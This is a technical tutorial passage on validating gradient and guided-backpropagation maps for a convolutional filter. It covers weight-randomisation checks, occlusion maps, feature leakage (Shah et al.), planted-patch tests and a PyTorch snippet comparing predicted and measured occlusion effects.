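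The first check works better when it compares filter 17 with all 127 other filters of its convolution rather than just one, since filter 18, for example, might detect something similar. No standard threshold exists for how different the maps should be. A useful reference is the correlation between filter 17's maps for the original photograph and for a copy with faint noise. If other filters' maps correlate with its original map as strongly as the noisy copy's map does, the map contains little information specific to filter 17.

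When the maps are too similar, we can subtract the average map of all 128 filters from filter 17's map. For plain gradients, this equals the gradient of the difference between filter 17's activation and the average activation of all the filters, so one backward pass is enough. The result shows which pixels raise filter 17's activation more than they raise the average activation. With guided backpropagation, the two calculations generally give different results, because dropping negative gradients isn't linear.

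The second check is easier to pass, because the signed correlation between a plain gradient map and one from a random network will probably be near zero. A high value would therefore be a clear warning, but a low value proves little. We should repeat the check with several random networks. Gradient sizes may differ greatly between the two networks, because an untrained network's batch normalisation does practically nothing in evaluation mode, but this doesn't affect the rank correlation.

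The test is more informative if we randomise only part of the network. Adebayo and colleagues started at the layer that produces the class scores, but nothing after our filter affects its map, so we start with the filter's own 1,152 weights and work back towards conv1. Shuffling these weights keeps their sizes the same, which avoids some of the problems with new random weights. If the map looks much the same after this shuffle, most of its structure comes from the photograph and the earlier layers.

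The same checks work for guided backpropagation, and the result should depend on depth. For a conv1 filter before its ReLU, the backward pass goes through no ReLUs, so the guided map is the kernel and changes completely with the weights. For the layer4 filter, the backward pass goes through many ReLUs, and the map is much more likely to reproduce the photograph.

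## Gradient maps checked against occlusion and planted objects

Scrambling a network's weights can show that a map doesn't depend on them, but it can't confirm that a map marks the right pixels. For that, we need another way to find the pixels that matter. We can cover part of a photograph and see whether the filter's activation changes, or build images in which only one part determines the right answer.

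### Covering one patch at a time

An occlusion map needs no gradients. We run a photograph through the network and record one unit's activation. Then we cover a small square of the photograph, run the network again and record the change in activation. We move the square a few pixels and repeat until we have covered the unit's whole receptive field. Each position of the square gives one value in the map.

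For the toy unit max(0, 2p − q − 1) with pixel values p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, covering p with black lowers the activation from 0.6 to 0, so p was raising the activation. Covering q instead increases the activation to 0.8, so q was lowering it.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used this method to measure the regions that individual units respond to. They studied two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained to classify the objects in ImageNet and the other to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They ran 200,000 images through both networks, about half showing objects and half scenes, and selected the images that activated each unit most. They covered part of each selected image with an 11×11 patch of random pixels, moved in steps of three pixels, which required about 5,000 copies of each image. Finally, they shifted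 the resulting maps so that the units' positions lined up, and averaged them.

The table gives the width of the regions in pixels, with the spread after the ± sign:

| Layer | Theoretical field | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| first pooling | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| second pooling | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| third convolution | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
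| fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| last pooling | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At the last pooling layer, the region measured by occlusion is about 37% as wide as the theoretical receptive field and covers about 14% of its area. Most of the theoretical field therefore has little effect on a unit, which is consistent with results from averaged gradients in other networks.

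### Fu's comparison with guided backpropagation

In AlexNet's third to fifth convolutional layers, most of Fu's averaged guided backpropagation maps were round spots in the middle of the theoretical receptive field. This surprised him, so he checked the maps with occlusion, which doesn't rely on gradients.

His occluders were squares of random noise, a tenth as wide as the theoretical field, and he moved them by half their width. For our layer2 filter, the same rule gives 17-pixel squares moved in steps of 8 pixels, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 covered copies of each photograph. Fu (2022) explains in *occluder discrepancy*, the code for this step, that an earlier version added each change in activation to every pixel under the occluder. This blurred the map, so the final version records the change only at the occluder's centre.

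The rule works poorly for our layer4 filter. A tenth of 899 pixels is 89, and a square of that size has only 16 positions on a 224-pixel image, so we would have to choose a smaller square.

Fu's occlusion maps show the size of each change in activation but not its direction. An activation can fall because the square hides a pattern that the filter responds to, or because it puts noise where the filter responds more strongly to a blank surface. He also covered parts of the images that gave each unit its lowest values. He then added together the guided backpropagation maps for the highest and lowest images, and the sum correlated almost perfectly with the occlusion maps.

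Fu doesn't say which of his three networks this result covers. The preceding discussion is about AlexNet, and his occlusion-map script, *occlude_script.py*, is also set to AlexNet, with the lines for VGG16 and ResNet18 disabled. Those lines can easily be enabled, so the script doesn't settle the question, and we can't count the result as evidence about residual networks.

Fu's irregular results for ResNet18 come from a different experiment, which tested a method neuroscientists often use to locate the region that a neuron responds to: showing an animal bars of light. Fu showed each unit 33,984 black or white bars and made a map by adding up the locations of the bars that produced at least half of the unit's strongest response to any bar. In AlexNet and VGG16, the centres of these maps matched the centres of the guided backpropagation maps less well in deeper layers, but in ResNet18 the match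 rose and fell from layer to layer.

Fu suspects the shortcuts but says the cause is unclear. His numbering of the layers may contribute, because it places the shortcuts' 1×1 convolutions, which have smaller receptive fields, among the ordinary ones. Bars were also weak stimuli. In AlexNet, a unit's best bar usually produced less than half the average response to its top ten photographs. The irregular pattern could therefore come from the bar maps, so it isn't good evidence that gradient maps fail in ResNet18.

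### Agreement about the filter or about the architecture

Fu also warns that pixels close to zero in both maps push up the correlation he used to compare them, and most pixels in a typical map are close to zero. For one unit in AlexNet's third convolution, the bar map and the guided backpropagation map had their bright areas in different places, but their correlation was still positive. Leaving out pixels with values below 0.1 didn't solve the problem.

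For the bar maps, he therefore added a second measure, intersection over union. A pixel counts as bright if its value is more than half the map's maximum, and the measure is the area that is bright in both maps divided by the area that is bright in at least one. For the comparison with occlusion, he reports only the correlation.

Two maps can also correlate because they both peak at the centre. For example, two round, bell-shaped spots in the middle of a 179-pixel square, with standard deviations of 20 and 30 pixels, have a correlation of 0.93, even if the filters detect completely different things. The architecture alone tends to produce such spots, as the route counts showed.

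The measurements by Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their two networks had learned different tasks, but the average widths of their regions differ by less than two pixels in every layer. The units differed more in what they responded to. When people named the common theme in the images that activated each unit most strongly, they found more units for objects and scenes in the later layers of the scene network than in those of the other network. The average size of a region therefore seems to depend mostly on the architecture, although the large spread in the last layer suggests that individual filters also differ.

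Averaging over images also hides differences between the gradient and occlusion maps. If a filter's preferred pattern is in a different place in each photograph, the occlusion map might mark it every time and the gradient map never, yet both averages could be round spots in the centre. To check whether a gradient map marks the right object, we have to compare it with the occlusion map for the same photograph.

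Comparing mismatched pairs of maps shows whether the agreement between gradients and occlusion is specific to the filter or comes from the architecture. On one photograph, we correlate filter 17's gradient map with its own occlusion map and with those of the other 127 filters in the same convolution. If the correlation is 0.95 for the matching pair and 0.94 for a typical mismatched pair, nearly all of the agreement comes from what the filters share. If the correlations are 0.6 and 0.1, the agreement is specific to filter 17. This needs no extra forward passes, because each covered photograph gives the activations of all 128 filters.

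### A digit beside a meaningless pattern

Occlusion can itself mislead, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a gradient map is right. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images in which they knew which part determined the label. Each image consists of two 28×28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

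A ResNet18 and a small fully connected network, both trained on these images, classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so an accurate map of what the networks relied on should mark the digit and leave the line pattern dark.

The gradient maps of the class score marked both blocks, in both kinds of network. After adversarial training, the maps marked only the digit.

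Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage. The digit is in one block in half of the training images and in the other block in the rest, so the network has to detect a digit in either place. The gradient therefore marks both the block that contains the digit and the block that could have contained it. To test this, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. The gradient maps of these networks marked the digit and left the line pattern dark, even without adversarial training.

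This can happen with a score as simple as t + b, where t measures the evidence for a 1 in the top block and b measures the evidence for a 1 in the bottom block. If the digit is at the top, t = 1 and b = 0. The score's derivative with respect to each is 1, but removing t lowers the score by 1, while removing b changes nothing because b is already zero.

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified case. Each input consists of an even number of blocks, all with a little noise, and one randomly chosen block in the first half also contains the signal that determines the label. For a network with a single hidden layer of unlimited width, they show that one of the classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient of the same size in every block of the first half and of zero in the second half. The gradient therefore identifies the blocks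 that can contain the signal, but not which of them contains it in a given input.

A test of this used inputs with ten values each. One of the first five values was +1 or −1, and the rest were zero. A network with 10,000 hidden units classified every test input correctly, but its gradients were equally large for all of the first five values. After adversarial training, the gradient was clearly largest for the nonzero value.

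These gradients all measure sensitivity correctly. A digit drawn over the line pattern could change the class score, and the gradient reflects this. Shah and colleagues agree that the result seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people use such maps to find the parts of an image that led to a prediction, and would mistakenly conclude that the line pattern was important.

The result doesn't hold for every task. In Yona and Greenfeld's photograph pairs, which were also in random order, the gradient maps marked only the photograph that determined the label. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but their network was much less accurate, and the irrelevant half contained a varied photograph instead of a simple line pattern. They also judged their example maps by eye, so they might have missed a weak gradient in the irrelevant half.

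### Planting a pattern for a hidden filter

Leakage could be weaker or stronger for a hidden filter than for the class scores Shah and colleagues tested, because the two depend on the image differently. ResNet34 averages each last-layer activation map over all 49 positions before computing the class scores, so evidence anywhere in the image can raise a score. A hidden unit sits at one position and depends mainly on the pixels around it.

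Leakage can still occur inside the unit's receptive field. If the layer2 filter responds to an eye anywhere near the centre of its square, its gradient may also mark places where there is no eye. The layer4 filter's field covers the whole image, so leakage can appear anywhere in its maps. A conv1 filter before its ReLU is the extreme case, because its gradient is the whole kernel even on a blank image.

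A hidden filter also has no label to tell us what it should respond to, so we need another way to get a known answer. For filter 17, we could adapt the design of Shah and colleagues:

1. Cut a small patch from one of the filter's top images, and another from a photograph on which the filter is barely active.
2. Paste both onto a plain background, inside the unit's 179-pixel square and equally far from its centre.
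3. Cover each patch in turn. Keep the image only if covering the first lowers the activation a lot and covering the second hardly changes it.
4. Add up the magnitudes of the gradient inside each patch and compare the totals.
5. Swap the patches and repeat the test.

If the second patch has almost as much gradient as the first, the map is a poor guide to what produced the activation. Step 3 relies on covering parts of the image, so this test is less independent than one based on labels.

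The patches should also appear at several places in the image. When Shah and colleagues tested the network trained only on digits at the top with digits at the bottom, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to its large receptive fields, which let a network use the image border to locate a pattern. A filter in layer4 could likewise respond to a pattern in one part of the image but not in another.

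### How covering can mislead

A photograph with a grey square on it is unlike anything in ImageNet. If the activation changes, it may be because the square hides something the filter responds to, or because the filter responds to the square itself. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges doesn't respond to a clear sky, but a grey square on the sky adds two vertical edges and can activate the filter. The occlusion map would then show a large change where the original photograph had nothing the filter responds to.

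One remedy is to train a new network on the covered images so that they are no longer unusual to it. Shah and colleagues did this with ordinary photographs. They trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, with the rest set to zero, and another on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest gradients. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

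Whenever Shah and colleagues kept less than 40% of the pixels, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest, both for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet18 on ten groups of ImageNet classes. With gradients from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. The test assumes that the new network relies on the same features as the old one, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

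A frozen filter can't be retrained, but Shah and colleagues also ran the test without retraining. The results were similar overall, though they varied more between architectures, particularly when few pixels remained.

The result of occlusion also depends on the fill colour. For the earlier unit that detects a dark line, covering the line with black doesn't change the activation, while covering it with white removes the whole activation. The choice of baseline had the same effect on integrated gradients.

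Filling the occluded region with random noise avoids a uniform colour, but Fu points out that noise may excite a unit that responds to fine texture about as much as the texture it replaces. An important region can then seem unimportant. Repeating the test with several fills shows which parts of the map depend on the fill.

Covering one square at a time can also miss patterns that occur twice. Suppose a filter's activation is the larger of two values, 0.8 for a left eye and 0.7 for a right eye. Covering the left eye lowers the activation by only 0.1 and covering the right eye doesn't change it, but covering both lowers it by 0.8.

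*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching for combinations of regions. The method divides each image into 64 regions and looks for a small set that produces a high class score when the rest of the image is hidden. The usual search adds the best remaining region at each step, which takes up to 2,080 forward passes per image (64 + 63 + … + 1) and can miss regions that are useful only together. Their method tries many random sets and gradually favours the regions that appear in the best ones. They tested it on ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP.

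We could apply the same search to a filter's activation, but the result would still depend on the baseline image that Gu and colleagues use to fill the hidden regions. They also judge the sets by how the network responds to covered images, rather than by checking them against a planted object.

### Small changes and removals

A gradient map and an occlusion map can disagree even when both are correct. A saturated unit has almost no gradient, even though removing the pattern it responds to would remove nearly all of its activation. Conversely, the score with the two digit blocks has a large gradient for a block whose removal doesn't change the score.

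To compare the two methods directly, we can use the gradient to predict what covering a square should do:

predicted change = Σ gradient × (new pixel value − old pixel value)

The sum runs over all the pixel values in the square. For the toy unit at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the predicted change from setting p to 0 is 2 × (−0.9) = −1.8, but the actual change is −0.6 because the ReLU stops the activation at zero. If we move p a tenth of the way to 0, the predicted and actual changes are both −0.18. The prediction stays exact until p has moved a third of the way, where the activation reaches zero.

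The following code does this for filter 17. It uses `model`, `image`, `grad`, `saved` and `keep` from the code for one gradient map:

```python
t = 1.0                          # 1 covers the square completely
measured, predicted = [], []

handle = model.layer2[3].bn2.register_forward_hook(keep)
with torch.no_grad():
    model(image)
    original = saved["map"][0, 17, 14, 14].item()
    for r in range(23, 186, 8):
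        for c in range(23, 186, 8):
            covered = image.clone()
            covered[:, :, r:r+17, c:c+17] *= 1 - t
            model(covered)
            new = saved["map"][0, 17, 14, 14].item()
            measured.append(new - original)
            predicted.append((grad * (covered - image)).sum().item())
handle.remove()
```

With `t = 1.0`, each square becomes the average ImageNet colour, which is zero after preprocessing. With `t = 0.01`, each pixel moves only 1% of the way there, and the measured and predicted changes should nearly match. If they don't, the gradient may belong to a different unit, or it may change so quickly that a 1% step is too large. A smaller `t` can help distinguish these two causes, although rounding errors dominate if `t` is too small.

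Raising `t` step by step then shows how large a change the gradient map can reliably describe on this photograph. If the two lists still rank the squares in a similar order at `t = 1.0`, the gradient is a reasonable guide to the effect of removing each part. If they match at `t = 0.01` but not at `t = 1.0`, the gradient correctly describes small changes, but we need the occlusion map to learn about removals.
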